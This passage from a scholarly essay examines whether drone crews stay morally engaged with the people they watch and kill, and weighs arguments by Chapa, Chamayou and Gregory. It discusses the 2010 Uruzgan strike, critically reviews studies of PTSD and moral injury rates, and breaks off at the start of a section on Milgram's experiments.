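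Part of his defence is that physical distance matters less than where human judgement enters. A drone crew can keep judging the scene as it changes, whereas the people who launch a cruise missile must decide before it leaves. In a 2021 essay, Chapa illustrated this with a British strike in the Syrian town of Abu Kamal, where Islamic State fighters had gathered a crowd to watch an execution. The Reaper crew could not hit the executioners without killing onlookers, so they fired at a sentry on a nearby roof, and the crowd and the fighters scattered.

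This closeness is more modest than the intimacy Blair and House describe. The crew only needed to see enough to find a better option than firing into the crowd or doing nothing, and they could do that without feeling attached to anyone. Britain publicised the strike because it went well, so it is not evidence of how crews usually perform, only that they can do this. Crews can also misjudge what they see, as they did with the Afghan convoy in 2010.

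Chapa has also argued that drone crews make a sacrifice when they kill, even though nobody is shooting at them. He borrows the idea from the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, who wrote that war requires soldiers to sacrifice their unwillingness to kill. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the crews sacrifice nothing, but it cannot show that a particular killing was right, since a murderer may have to overcome the same reluctance.

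Enemark (2023) notes in *Moralities of Drone Violence* that Chapa can easily see how crews might suffer moral injury. Chapa also distinguishes the pilot from the many analysts who contribute to a strike, because only the pilot experiences pulling the trigger. If Chapa is right, dividing the work among many people may not spread the feeling of responsibility as evenly as Bandura's theory suggests.

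### Chamayou's suspicion

Chamayou thinks much of this talk of closeness is propaganda. In his book *Théorie du drone* (2013), he argues that stories about traumatised operators arose as a concerted response to the charge that drones turn war into a video game, and that they gave "a veneer of humanity to an instrument of mechanical murder". The geographer Derek Gregory sets out the argument and replies to it in *Theory of the drone 9*, a post on his blog Geographical Imaginations.

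Chamayou traces the stories to an Associated Press report of August 2008 that crews were suffering some of the same psychological stresses as troops on the battlefield. Further down, the reporter admitted that none of the five crew members he had interviewed said they were particularly troubled by their mission. According to Chamayou, later coverage also opens with a bold claim and then denies it further down. He also cites a 2012 lecture in which Ortega said that crews mostly blamed their stress on working conditions, such as long hours at a screen and changing shifts, not on having seen people die.

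The 2014 panel did roughly what Chamayou describes when it answered the PlayStation charge with a newspaper story about stress. But the evidence for a coordinated campaign is weak. The Associated Press report appeared almost two years before Alston's, so it can't have been a reply to him, though people were already comparing drones to games. Gregory also points out that an Air Force paper dismissed as "sensational" the claim that drone crews had more PTSD than troops at the front. The Air Force would be unlikely to dismiss that claim if it were trying to spread it.

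The stories of suffering could be true even if an air force publicised them for selfish reasons. Chamayou is less dismissive than his best-known phrases suggest. He thinks it absurd to diagnose drone crews with PTSD, because they inflict trauma and do not witness it in person. But he recommends investigating them for what the psychologist Rachel MacNair calls perpetration-induced traumatic stress, which comes from having harmed others. He leaves open whether the screen protects operators from what they do or forces them to confront it. Gregory notes that the American diagnostic manual also allows for trauma from images that people see on a screen at work.

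Sympathy for the man who fired can displace sympathy for the people he hit, as critics complain, but it doesn't have to. In his earlier article, Enemark proposed forbidding strikes unless friendly ground forces need immediate protection, partly to spare operators from moral injury. If governments adopted this rule, it would save people on the ground as well as protect crews.

Gregory's main reply is that Chamayou's evidence doesn't prove the critics right. Suppose that most crews do carry out their missions calmly. It does not follow that they take their responsibilities less seriously than the pilots of ordinary strike aircraft. Gregory finds some of their language repugnant, but expects to hear the same from other military personnel. He thinks that operators probably move between detachment and distress as events unfold. (He also doubts that they feel equally close to everyone they see,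 a point that belongs with the case for the channel and the institution.)

This reply helps crews more than it helps the closeness view. If calm operators may be taking great care, distress is not needed as proof of care, and defenders of drones can no longer use operators' distress as one of their favourite answers to the slogan. Evidence that closeness changes what crews do would support their case better.

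### Testable predictions

If closeness works as its defenders say, sharper images and longer watching should increase both distress and restraint. Douglas Pryer, a writer on military ethics whom Enemark quotes, predicts the increase in distress, expecting more cases of moral injury as sensors improve and killing becomes more intimate.

Enemark argues that a conscientious operator who knows that a killing may haunt him has a reason to hold back, beyond what the law requires. He therefore thinks it may be important not to remove the risk of moral injury entirely, since people on the ground benefit from the restraint it encourages. His most striking case of refusal comes from Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine Corps officer, who reports that members of an American drone unit refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen, before the CIA killed him in 2011. They thought it illegal to kill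 an American without a trial. They could have made that objection without ever seeing him, so the case doesn't test the screen's role in restraint.

Restraint is also hard to interpret because a better picture helps a crew notice a child in the courtyard or realise that it has the wrong man. Crews might then call off more strikes simply because they make fewer mistakes. To isolate the effect of closeness, researchers would need cases in which the target's identity was certain and no civilians were nearby. They would then have to ask whether crews who had watched the target for weeks were more reluctant to strike than crews who had watched for minutes. The missions would also have to be similar, because planned killings differ greatly from the defence of troops under fire.

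A 2013 proposal suggests a cleaner test. Scott Fitzsimmons and Karina Singha recommended that the US Air Force cover the victims on drone crews' screens with simple graphics, in real time, to spare the crews from haunting memories. If the closeness view is right, this would work, but it would also make crews more willing to fire. If crews slept better but held back just as often, then seeing victims would affect their suffering but not their restraint. If neither changed, the view would be wrong about both. Nobody should run this experiment on a battlefield, but a simulator could show whether hiding the person changes the decision to shoot.

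## The view that the channel and the institution decide

An air force could hide a strike's victims behind graphics by changing only its software. The crew would then see something different on the same screen, while operating the same aircraft from thousands of miles away. Some writers conclude from such cases that a screen has no fixed moral effect. They think moral engagement depends on what the screen shows, what the operator can do about it, who else the operator hears, and what the organisation expects and rewards.

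Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, made part of this case before the PlayStation slogan appeared. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she warned that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that makes it easier for people to distance themselves from the harm they do. Following Grossman, she thought that remoteness itself encourages this, but one of her best examples concerns the layout of a display. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The controllers thought the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display left out the rate at which its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out from successive readings in the middle of a fight, which would have been difficult however much they cared about airline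 passengers.

The organisation around the display matters too. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people flew a simulator with an automated aid. When participants had to justify their strategies and results, they made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. Nobody's life was at stake, so the experiment is evidence about attention, which is only the first part of moral engagement.

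### What a crew adds to the picture

In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing*, the philosopher Peter Asaro accepts that drone crews know they are killing real people. But in a passage reproduced on Geographical Imaginations, he says they are less aware of how much they contribute to what they see. A thermal camera registers only differences in temperature, so the crew has to decide whether a warm figure is a soldier or a civilian. Asaro thinks crews could still make mistakes with even the sharpest camera, because they take no part in the life they are watching.

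The attack on the Afghan convoy in February 2010 shows how such mistakes build up. Gregory (2011), in *From a View to a Kill*, recounts what a Predator crew said as it followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province. The sensor operator found it odd that the men had cold spots on their chests, and the pilot explained that people there had lately been hiding things in their clothes. When the travellers got out to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The cold spots and the prayers were real, but the crew supplied their meaning. An image analyst reported at least one child, and the pilot complained that the analyst was quick to call out children but not rifles. When the controller with the ground troops asked how old the children were, the answer was "potential adolescents".

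Asaro also thinks that having so few possible actions affects how a drone crew sees people. A soldier on the ground can bandage someone or help push a stalled car, whereas the crew can only watch and choose whether to kill. He argues that the crew sorts everyone into friends, enemies and potential enemies because it cannot act on any other category.

This claim is too stark. The British crew at Abu Kamal scattered a crowd by firing at a sentry. Ukrainian pilots have a reason to see a Russian soldier as a possible prisoner, because they earn more points for helping to capture him than for killing him. But these exceptions fit Asaro's underlying idea, since in each case the crew had another option and could use another category. Drone crews most obviously lack a way to ask questions. Soldiers at a roadblock could have stopped the three vehicles in Uruzgan and looked inside, while the Predator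 crew could only keep watching.

### Whose voices the crew hears

Gregory argues in *Drone geographies* that crews become close to their own troops but not to local residents, because radio and chat rooms connect them with the troops but not with the residents. An American commander who insisted that his crews were not detached described hearing gunfire and a soldier's call for help, then doing everything possible to get the soldier out of trouble. When the Predator pilot Matt Martin wrote that he knew people on the ground, he meant American soldiers and marines. The troops show concern for the crews as well. In *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) quotes a French drone pilot who said that people in the operation zone wish the crew a safe trip back when the aircraft leaves.

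A crew can therefore be deeply engaged with one group and hardly engaged with another. Grossman argued that feeling accountable to comrades helps soldiers overcome their reluctance to kill. Gregory suggests that this accountability may help explain why strikes in support of troops in contact with the enemy kill more civilians. The usual explanation is that there is less time to check for civilians.

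Haste does not explain the Uruzgan attack very well. The Predator crew began following the vehicles before it was fully light, and the helicopters that attacked did not get clearance until a quarter past nine. By then the convoy was twelve miles from the village that American troops were going to search, and was no longer driving towards it. An Air Force investigation concluded that the Predator pilot's desire to support those troops had made him eager to find weapons, which influenced his reports. The crew probably had other motives too, since it had hoped to hit one of the vehicles itself and was annoyed to learn that a Reaper was coming to attack them.

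The lines of communication made the crew's bias more dangerous. The controller on the ground had no laptop and could not see the video. The analysts could communicate with the Predator crew but not directly with the troops. The controller therefore depended on the crew for information about the children, and the crew wanted an attack. An Army inquiry condemned the crew's "unprofessional and inaccurate reporting", which seems fair. Still, a direct line from the analysts to the controller might have saved the people in the convoy, even if the crew still wanted an attack.

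An air force also decides where its crews work. France had successfully tested flying drones from home, but it based its Reaper crews in Niger, partly because its military culture values contact with the enemy. When Jeangène Vilmer asked crew members whether they felt they were fighting a remote war, all of them said no, because they had deployed. They may have had reason to play down their remoteness, since they were serving personnel talking to a researcher from a defence ministry institute. Crews can also feel close to a war without feeling close to the people who live where it is fought.

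### Masks and addresses

In *Killing in High Definition*, Fitzsimmons and Sangha propose that graphics mask a drone crew's picture only when the crew launches a weapon. The crew would still see the unmasked picture while searching for people and tracking them. Commanders would keep an unmasked view on a separate screen, and the air force would record it for later review. Fitzsimmons and Sangha want to give drone crews the protection that Second World War bomber crews got from height.

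Fitzsimmons and Sangha deny that masking the crews' view would make them more willing to kill. They point out that crews with an unmasked view have already killed thousands of people, and that commanders decide when to attack. But a count of the strikes carried out leaves out any that Campo's interviewees prevented by questioning an order. Fitzsimmons and Sangha also write that watching a man with his family makes it difficult to kill him, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that there is no evidence that the images discourage strikes.

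A more serious problem is that a mask of graphics appearing at launch could hide a civilian who walked into the blast zone while the crew could still steer the missile away. The software could leave bystanders visible, but it would have to distinguish them from the intended victims, which the Uruzgan crew failed to do in hours of watching.

The RAF tried to make crews think more about the people they could not see. A senior commander quoted by Ligman said it had dropped the word "compound" because crews should think of a building as 34 Acacia Drive "so you don't hit it". The address, which could belong to any British suburb, doesn't change the image, but it reminds crews that people may be inside, where the camera can't show them.

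The reminder can mislead, because some houses do contain bomb factories. A crew that wrongly imagines a family inside loses a target, but the opposite mistake may kill a family. We don't know whether the new wording changed what crews did, and they might eventually say "house" as mechanically as they once said "compound". The explanation for the new wording comes from one unnamed officer.

Such choices can outlast the reasons for them. In a review of work on rescue drones, Longo argues that habits formed around a display gradually become procedures, and that these procedures are then added to the display as prompts. A legal duty to think about civilians may become a box that the operator has to tick, and an operator in a hurry can tick it without thinking about them.

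### One strike through three feeds

Imagine a crew with orders to kill a bomb maker who is standing alone in the yard of a house. The crew fires, and ten seconds later a girl of about eight comes out. The missile will take another twenty seconds to arrive, and the crew can still steer it into an empty field.

The crew, watching a silent thermal feed, notices a second, smaller figure but may not realise she is a child. The feed does little to help the crew weigh the harm. Gregory cites Nasser Hussain, who thinks the silence makes people on the screen seem ghostly, as though they were not alive even before the strike. With so little to go on, restraint depends heavily on the rules. A crew that must divert the missile whenever an unidentified person appears can save the girl without knowing who she is. If the missile lands, the crew may watch two bodies cool and be haunted by the sight, but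 may never learn whom it killed.

A colour feed lets the crew recognise the girl at once, and seeing her clearly makes it easier to give her death weight. But over a radio link to friendly troops nearby, the crew has just heard a soldier say that one of the man's bombs killed two of the soldier's friends that morning. Hearing him gives weight to other lives and makes it harder to turn the missile away. Afterwards the crew knows what it did and can respond, though the soldier's thanks may discourage it from dwelling on the girl. Because the colour and the radio may have opposite effects on restraint, a researcher who added both at once and found no difference could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

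Suppose the colour and the radio remain, but graphics cover people from the moment of launch. The crew saw the man clearly when it decided to fire, so the channel supported noticing and weighing up to that point. When the girl comes out, the crew sees at most another graphic. Restraint depends on the officer at the unmasked screen, who has twenty seconds to notice her and speak up. The crew may sleep better, but it can't regret her death or report it unless someone tells it what happened. Responding to the harm falls to the people with the recording. If they do this well, the institution may remain engaged even though the crew does not.

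### Results that would refute this view

A critic might say that this view can explain any result and so predicts nothing. If a crew sees clearly and holds back, defenders of the view can credit the clear image, but they can also blame the orders if a crew sees clearly and attacks civilians anyway. To meet this objection, they have to say in advance which change in the channel or the institution will affect which part of moral engagement.

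Researchers could test Gregory's argument by showing trained crews the same ambiguous video in a simulator. Half would hear troops asking for help, and the rest would read the same information in plain text. The argument implies that the crews who hear the voices would report more weapons and fewer children. If both groups describe the people in the same way, Gregory is wrong about how the radio affects what crews see.

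The masking proposal needs a different test because the graphics appear only after launch. In that test, a bystander could walk into the blast zone while the missile was in flight, with no officer available to warn the crew. If crews whose screens masked people diverted as many missiles as other crews, hiding people would not weaken this kind of restraint. Experiments that blur a victim's face test a simpler version of the idea. For the British practice, researchers could call the same building a house for some crews and a compound for others. If both groups gave similar estimates of how many people were inside and were equally willing to fire, the choice of word would not matter.

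Other results would count against the whole view. An experiment could compare how much harm people do to someone they see through a window and to someone they see on a screen, with the same sound, controls and rules. If they did more harm through the screen, and the difference stayed about the same however researchers changed the picture, sound and available actions, screens would have a fixed effect. If each person was consistently careful or careless across all interfaces and rules, character would matter more than the channel or the institution.

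One sensor operator's testimony suggests that the operator matters too. He told the artist Omer Fast that the work came to feel more and more like real life, as if he were there. He also said that over the same period, which Gregory puts at six to twelve months, "you become emotionally distant". The camera and the rules need not have changed in that time, so an account based on the channel and the institution also has to allow for the effect of repetition on the person watching.

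## How often drone crews develop PTSD and moral injury, and what the rates show

Repeated strikes could make operators distant, as that sensor operator described, or make them ill. Medical researchers can count how many become ill, and both sides of the argument about screens have drawn conclusions from the counts. Lee treated mental trauma among crews as a sign of moral engagement, while others suspect that low rates of PTSD mean the screen has numbed people. Both inferences depend on the rates being reliable and on morally engaged operators being more likely to become ill.

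### Medical records and questionnaires

In February 2013 the New York Times reported that drone pilots developed PTSD at rates similar to those of traditional combatants. Matthews, in *Stress among UAV Operators*, noted that little scientific evidence existed either way. The research behind the story compared drone pilots mainly with pilots of crewed aircraft. According to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber examined 12 mental health outcomes in the records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. All had served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011. They found no significant difference between the groups after adjusting for other ways in which the groups differed.

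*Eye in the sky*, Wallace and Costello's review of this research, reports that 8.2 per cent of the drone pilots and 6 per cent of the other pilots had at least one recorded outcome. These outcomes included family problems that needed only counselling. Three drone pilots and twenty other pilots had PTSD, or about 0.9 new cases per 1,000 drone pilots a year and 0.7 per 1,000 other pilots. Three cases are too few to show that the rates were the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drone pilots ran from 0.3 to 2.7, so their true rate could have been less than half that of other pilots or nearly four times as high.

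Otto and Webber also did not study other drone crew members separately. Air Force medical records up to mid-2019 show that drone pilots were much less likely than airmen in other jobs to receive a mental health diagnosis. But sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators had a PTSD rate about a third higher than airmen in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments. These crew members watch the same strikes as the pilots, so the difference may have more to do with who becomes a pilot and who is willing to see a doctor.

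Medical records miss anyone who never asks for help. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used an anonymous online questionnaire instead. Chappelle's group, at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, has produced many of the American figures. The researchers looked for people with at least one symptom of intrusion, three of avoidance and two of arousal, all at least moderately severe. Of 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and coordinators, 47 (4.3 per cent) met this standard, and only 17 of those reached the score that usually marks a high risk of PTSD. The researchers placed the 4.3 per cent rate at the low end of the 4 to 18 per cent range that others had found among troops returning from war.

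For *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), Chappelle's group surveyed 715 people who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened, and 6.15 per cent met the symptom criteria. This survey left out people without such exposure and used a newer questionnaire, so the figure doesn't show that crews had got worse since the earlier survey. Operators were more likely to meet the criteria the more often they had seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or had felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. This was true whether or not anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders.

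A PTSD rate can miss other psychological problems among drone crews. The British survey, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, found no probable PTSD among the operators, and as a group they were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other parts of the British forces. Yet 30 per cent had milder symptoms of PTSD that were likely to affect their work, 20 per cent had moderate symptoms of depression, 41 per cent reported potentially hazardous drinking, and 70 per cent said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning.

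### Healthy soldiers and the video game explanation

The strongest evidence of low rates comes from *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), which analysed the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Of the operators, 3.26 per cent had a PTSD diagnosis, compared with 6.87 per cent of the other soldiers. (Xue and colleagues wrongly give the operators' figure as 8.2 per cent.) The operators were younger on average and had higher aptitude scores. After adjusting for these and other differences, Nelson and colleagues found that the operators' hazard of a PTSD diagnosis, meaning their chance of receiving one at any given time, was 34 per cent lower.

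One explanation that Nelson and colleagues call "plausible" is that operators might come to react like video game players, with each remote experience affecting them less than the one before. Their source for this idea is Alston's 2010 report, which cited no study of operators. Nelson and colleagues also suggest that the job may attract or select resilient people, and that operators may hide symptoms to keep working.

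The study's own data give little support to the idea that the work numbs operators. Operators were less likely than other soldiers to fill in a PTSD questionnaire, but those who did scored about the same after adjustment. If the work had numbed them, their scores might have been lower. This comparison is also weak evidence, because only 178 operators took the questionnaire and clinicians probably gave it mainly to people who already seemed unwell.

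The adjusted hazard is also hard to interpret because Nelson and colleagues controlled for whether soldiers had taken the questionnaire and how they had scored. The figure therefore partly compares operators with soldiers who had reported similar symptoms. Operators may have received fewer diagnoses because clinicians were slower to recognise PTSD in people who had watched the war on a monitor.

The records don't show which operators had killed anyone or watched anyone die. The Army's Gray Eagle carries missiles, but many operators scout for targets or inspect the damage afterwards. The comparison group included soldiers who had been shot at or caught in explosions. Adjusting for the time since a soldier's last deployment can't remove that difference, because two soldiers who came home in the same month may have had very different experiences. The operators faced less danger, which could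 explain their lower rate without any theory that remote warfare feels like a video game.

### Long hours and dead bystanders

Drone crews mostly attribute their stress to working conditions. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same survey that produced the 4.3 per cent figure. About 11 per cent of respondents reported high distress. Respondents named too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. British operators also complained most often about when they had to work. If work schedules cause most of the distress, it is poor evidence that crews' consciences are troubled, because people on night shifts in any job would feel it too.

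Tiredness may account for part of the PTSD figure. An operator who works nights for months may sleep badly, snap at his family, lose interest in his hobbies, feel numb, and feel cut off from other people. On the questionnaire, the first two are symptoms of arousal and the other three are symptoms of avoidance. If all five are at least moderately severe, he needs only one intrusive symptom, such as a disturbing memory of a strike, to count among the 4.3 per cent.

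The crews' answers don't show that work stress causes the worst cases. The researchers asked about sources of occupational stress and told respondents that medical leaders would use the results to advise commanders on working conditions, which invites complaints about things a commander can change. Nearly everyone in a drone squadron also works shifts, while fewer have felt responsible for a bystander's death. Shift work can therefore be the most common complaint even if the worst cases have another cause, such as a bystander's death.

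The figures on working hours are also ambiguous, because longer hours in this job mean more time spent watching a war. In the 2014 analysis, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely to meet the symptom criteria as those who worked less, and people with more than two years at their station were about 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. Chappelle and colleagues defined exposure as time spent watching live operations and didn't ask what people had seen. When they included every other factor they had measured, both effects shrank and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance.

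In the 2019 survey, which did ask what people had seen, PTSD-level symptoms were still associated with long hours, but also with witnessing bystander deaths and feeling responsible for them. Comparisons with colleagues who don't watch combat suggest that the work itself has a modest effect. Wallace and Costello describe an earlier Air Force survey in which 5 per cent of armed drone crews had high PTSD scores, compared with 2 per cent of airmen in non-combat jobs. But the rates of PTSD symptoms were almost identical among intelligence staff who watched combat footage (2.5 per cent) and other people in the same units (2 per cent), although the intelligence staff were more distressed.

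Long hours and bad shifts therefore probably explain most of the everyday distress among drone crews, but they explain less convincingly why bystanders' deaths matter so much.

### The people missing from the figures

Pilots have a strong reason to hide their symptoms. The US Air Force takes them off flying duty after a mental health diagnosis, and even those who recover may wait three months to a year to fly again. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, said in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that taking a common type of antidepressant also took operators off flying duty. He added that some doctors still believed drone operators couldn't have trauma because they had never deployed.

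Wallace and Costello cite research in which military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder in an anonymous survey as in a health screening that identified them. This helps explain why fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in the records that Otto and Webber examined, while 4.3 per cent reported PTSD-level symptoms in Chappelle's anonymous survey. Even the survey figure may be too low, because commanders sent the invitations, some crew members may have doubted that their answers were anonymous, and about half of those invited did not take part. It could also be too high if people with symptoms were especially keen to report them.

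A survey of people still in the job also misses those who have left. If ten people in a squadron of a hundred develop PTSD and six of them leave, a later survey will find four cases among the remaining 94, a rate of 4.3 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether departures have distorted the real figures this much. Other branches lose ill people too, so the effect on comparisons between branches may be smaller.

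Departures would matter even more if those most troubled by killing were the ones who left. If calmer people replace people like Lee's interviewee Jake, who could no longer bring himself to kill, a squadron's health figures will improve, but its moral engagement may get worse.

### Whether someone who kills can have PTSD

The PTSD diagnosis is also in dispute. Chamayou rejects it for people who inflict trauma without witnessing it in person, and Xue and colleagues write that remote killing often does not meet the exposure requirement in the American diagnostic manual.

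The current edition, DSM-5, lists four ways to meet that requirement. A person can go through the traumatic event, see it happen to others in person, or learn that it happened to a close relative or friend. The fourth way is repeated or extreme exposure to the event's distressing details. Exposure through television or other electronic media counts only if it is part of the person's work. Someone whose job involves repeatedly watching strikes and their aftermath on a screen can therefore qualify.

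The manual does not exclude people who caused the event. A sensor operator who guides a missile and then watches a wounded man die has the same exposure as an analyst who only watches. Chamayou is right that the operator doesn't see the death in person, but the fourth route doesn't require that. His book came out in 2013, the same year as DSM-5, so he was presumably arguing from the previous edition.

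That edition did cause problems for drone crews, because it required a person to have responded to the event with intense fear, helplessness or horror. An operator who felt calm during a strike and guilty a week later would not strictly have qualified. Otto and Webber's records all date from when that edition was in use, which is another reason not to conclude much from their three cases.

Most of the survey figures depend less on the exposure rule. Chappelle's 2014 questionnaire counted symptoms but did not establish which event caused them. A quarter of the respondents had deployed to combat before joining the drone force, so some may have reported symptoms from those earlier tours.

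Chamayou's objection identifies a real weakness. A PTSD diagnosis shows that someone is suffering after exposure to something terrible, but it doesn't distinguish fear of what he saw from regret for what he did.

### From illness to conscience

Suppose two squadrons have a hundred people each, and four people in each squadron have PTSD. Suppose also that we could somehow know who was morally engaged when they acted.

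| | Squadron A: ill | Squadron A: well | Squadron B: ill | Squadron B: well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 3 | 87 | 1 | 9 |
| Not engaged | 1 | 9 | 3 | 87 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 4 | 96 |

Ninety people in Squadron A are morally engaged, compared with ten in Squadron B, but a health survey would find the same rate of 4 per cent in both.

In real crews, both engaged and disengaged operators can fall ill or stay well. An engaged operator may fall ill because he can't forget the bystander his missile killed. Another may stay well because he noticed a bystander in time and called off the shot, or because he thought hard about a strike and still believes it was right. An operator who never gave his targets a thought may fall ill after watching militants murder villagers, which Yackley said stayed with crews more than the aftermath of their own strikes. Some operators who kill carelessly will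 also stay well.

A high rate of PTSD is no more informative about moral engagement than a low one. If 20 per cent of a squadron had PTSD, its members might be unusually conscientious, or they might have spent two years working twelve-hour shifts watching other people commit atrocities.

The difficulty can be put exactly. Let *p* be the proportion of a squadron that is engaged, *e* the rate of illness among engaged people, and *d* the rate among the rest. The overall rate is then

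*pe* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A survey measures only this total, so a researcher would also need to know *e* and *d* to work out *p*. If 10 per cent of engaged people and 4 per cent of the others fell ill, an overall rate of 4 per cent would mean that nobody in the squadron was engaged. If those two rates were reversed, the same overall rate would mean that everybody was. Engaged people could be healthier if their caution spared them the sight of dead bystanders. No study of drone crews has measured *e* and *d* separately.

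Numbness is a symptom of PTSD, which further complicates Lee's inference from trauma to engagement. In the 2014 survey, 62 per cent of the operators who met the criteria for PTSD said they felt emotionally numb or unable to have loving feelings for people close to them, and more than 90 per cent felt distant or cut off from others. A person may have fallen ill because he cared about what he did, and the illness may then make it harder for him to care about the next person on his screen. Lee's inference may therefore be correct for the period before such a person fell ill but not for the period after.

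The 2019 finding on felt responsibility is more relevant to conscience, since a person who feels responsible for a death is judging his own part in it. But the newer questionnaire counts self-blame for a traumatic event as a symptom of PTSD, so the link between responsibility and illness may exist partly because the researchers measured much the same feeling twice.

### What moral injury adds

Moral injury is better evidence of moral engagement than PTSD because it involves a judgement about right and wrong. Someone can develop PTSD after an earthquake, which is nobody's fault, but a crew member who feels guilty about a strike has to believe that it hurt someone and that the harm mattered. According to the Special Operations Association of America, the American diagnostic manual has included moral injury since September 2025 among the problems that deserve clinical attention but aren't mental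 disorders.

There is no generally accepted threshold for diagnosing moral injury, so there is no rate to compare with the figures for PTSD. Researchers have instead studied which experiences are associated with it. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, August 2026), the School of Aerospace Medicine's latest analysis, draws on answers from just under 370 people in the drone force.

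Participants reported how often they had encountered 16 kinds of event in remote combat and how much support they received from their leaders and peers. They also completed the Moral Injury Events Scale. Colon Rivera and colleagues grouped its nine statements into witnessing wrongs, committing wrongs, and betrayal. They ran 128 analyses, one for each combination of event, source of support and outcome. The outcomes were the scores for the three groups and an overall moral injury score.

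Exposure to combat events was related to moral injury about twice as strongly as support was. The events that mattered most were those involving non-combatants and those that gave people a sense of responsibility. The finding about non-combatants is some evidence against the claim that victims seem unreal on a screen. If crews saw everyone below as a blip, whether someone was a civilian should matter much less to them.

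Support from leaders mattered more than support from peers, and was mainly linked to feeling less betrayed. It also changed how strongly events involving non-combatants were related to moral injury. Support sometimes seemed to protect people, but in other cases the pattern was more complicated. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people with supportive colleagues may worry more about letting them down, and that those who have seen the most troubling events may already have left. The researchers did not show that these departures caused the pattern.

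These effects of support on the link between events and moral injury are the least certain part of the analysis. They reached statistical significance two to three times as often as chance would predict, which works out to roughly 13 to 19 of the 128 tests instead of about six. But the tests used the same people and overlapping questions, so a single fluke could produce several positive results.

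The scale is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures whether people have encountered events they consider wrong or a betrayal more than whether they carry lasting guilt or shame. Someone who has often watched civilians die will naturally be more likely to agree that he has seen morally wrong things. The result for leaders has a similar problem. One statement is about feeling betrayed by leaders, and a person who agrees with it is unlikely to describe those leaders as supportive. Since participants answered everything at about the same time, the analysis can't show that better leadership would prevent moral injury, although that seems likely enough to be worth trying.

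The part of the scale on wrongs that people think they have committed themselves is the most relevant to moral engagement, because a person can be appalled by what others do on his screen and still be careless about his own actions. However, the events involving non-combatants and responsibility were most strongly linked to the part on witnessing.

Even guilt about one's own actions comes after the act. A sensor operator might guide a missile without thinking about the harm, learn the next day that the dead man was a farmer, and feel guilty for the rest of his life. His guilt is good evidence that he responds to the harm now, but he may not have noticed or weighed it when doing so could still have saved the farmer. Enemark hopes that the fear of moral injury will make operators hold back, but a questionnaire about past events can't show whether it does. Researchers would have to record what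 operators did before a strike and then follow them for years, including those who left.

### The study Congress ordered

A larger American study is due this month. Steven Horsford, a congressman from Nevada, the state where Creech Air Force Base is, proposed it in the House of Representatives in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025). The proposal is Section 737 of the 2026 defence act, which gives the Pentagon a year from enactment to report, according to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). As of early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the results.

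Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon must estimate how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone operators and the analysts who study their footage. It must compare these groups with aircrews who fly aboard combat aircraft and with troops in other roles, and assess whether the available mental health care is adequate. It must also examine shift work, lost sleep, civilian casualties and the experience of remotely watching people die. If the researchers measure all of these in the same people, they could test the work-stress explanation much better than the earlier surveys did.

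Including analysts is an improvement, since they watch the same footage and take part in the decisions. But a drone specialist said in DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) that the study was unlikely to cover the short-range FPV fighting seen in Ukraine, because American forces have so little experience of it. Horsford's text also mentions members of the armed forces and civilian personnel but not veterans. If the Pentagon surveys only people still doing the work, it will again miss those who left because they could no longer bear it.

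Horsford lists "emotional disengagement" as a stressor, which at least acknowledges that operators may stop reacting to what they see. Horsford treats this as a problem for the operator's health, but a disengaged operator may feel well and be more dangerous to the people below. The list does not require the Pentagon to find out how often crews questioned an order or called off a strike.

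## Experiments on harming others through a machine

Health records and interviews can't show whether a drone pilot would have held back if the victim had been in the room. Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can have similar people do the same harm in person or from a distance. Researchers can't let volunteers kill people, so they have used actors, insects, small sums of money and imagined victims instead.

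### Milgram's four distances

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known series of these experiments in the early 1960s. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. After each wrong answer from a "learner", the volunteer had to give him a stronger electric shock, rising in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When volunteers objected, the experimenter told them to go on. Across four versions, each with forty men, Milgram moved the learner closer to the volunteer and counted how many volunteers obeyed to the end.

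| Version | What the volunteer perceived | Obeyed to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Learner in another room, pounding on the wall at 300 volts and later silent | 26 of 40 (65%) |
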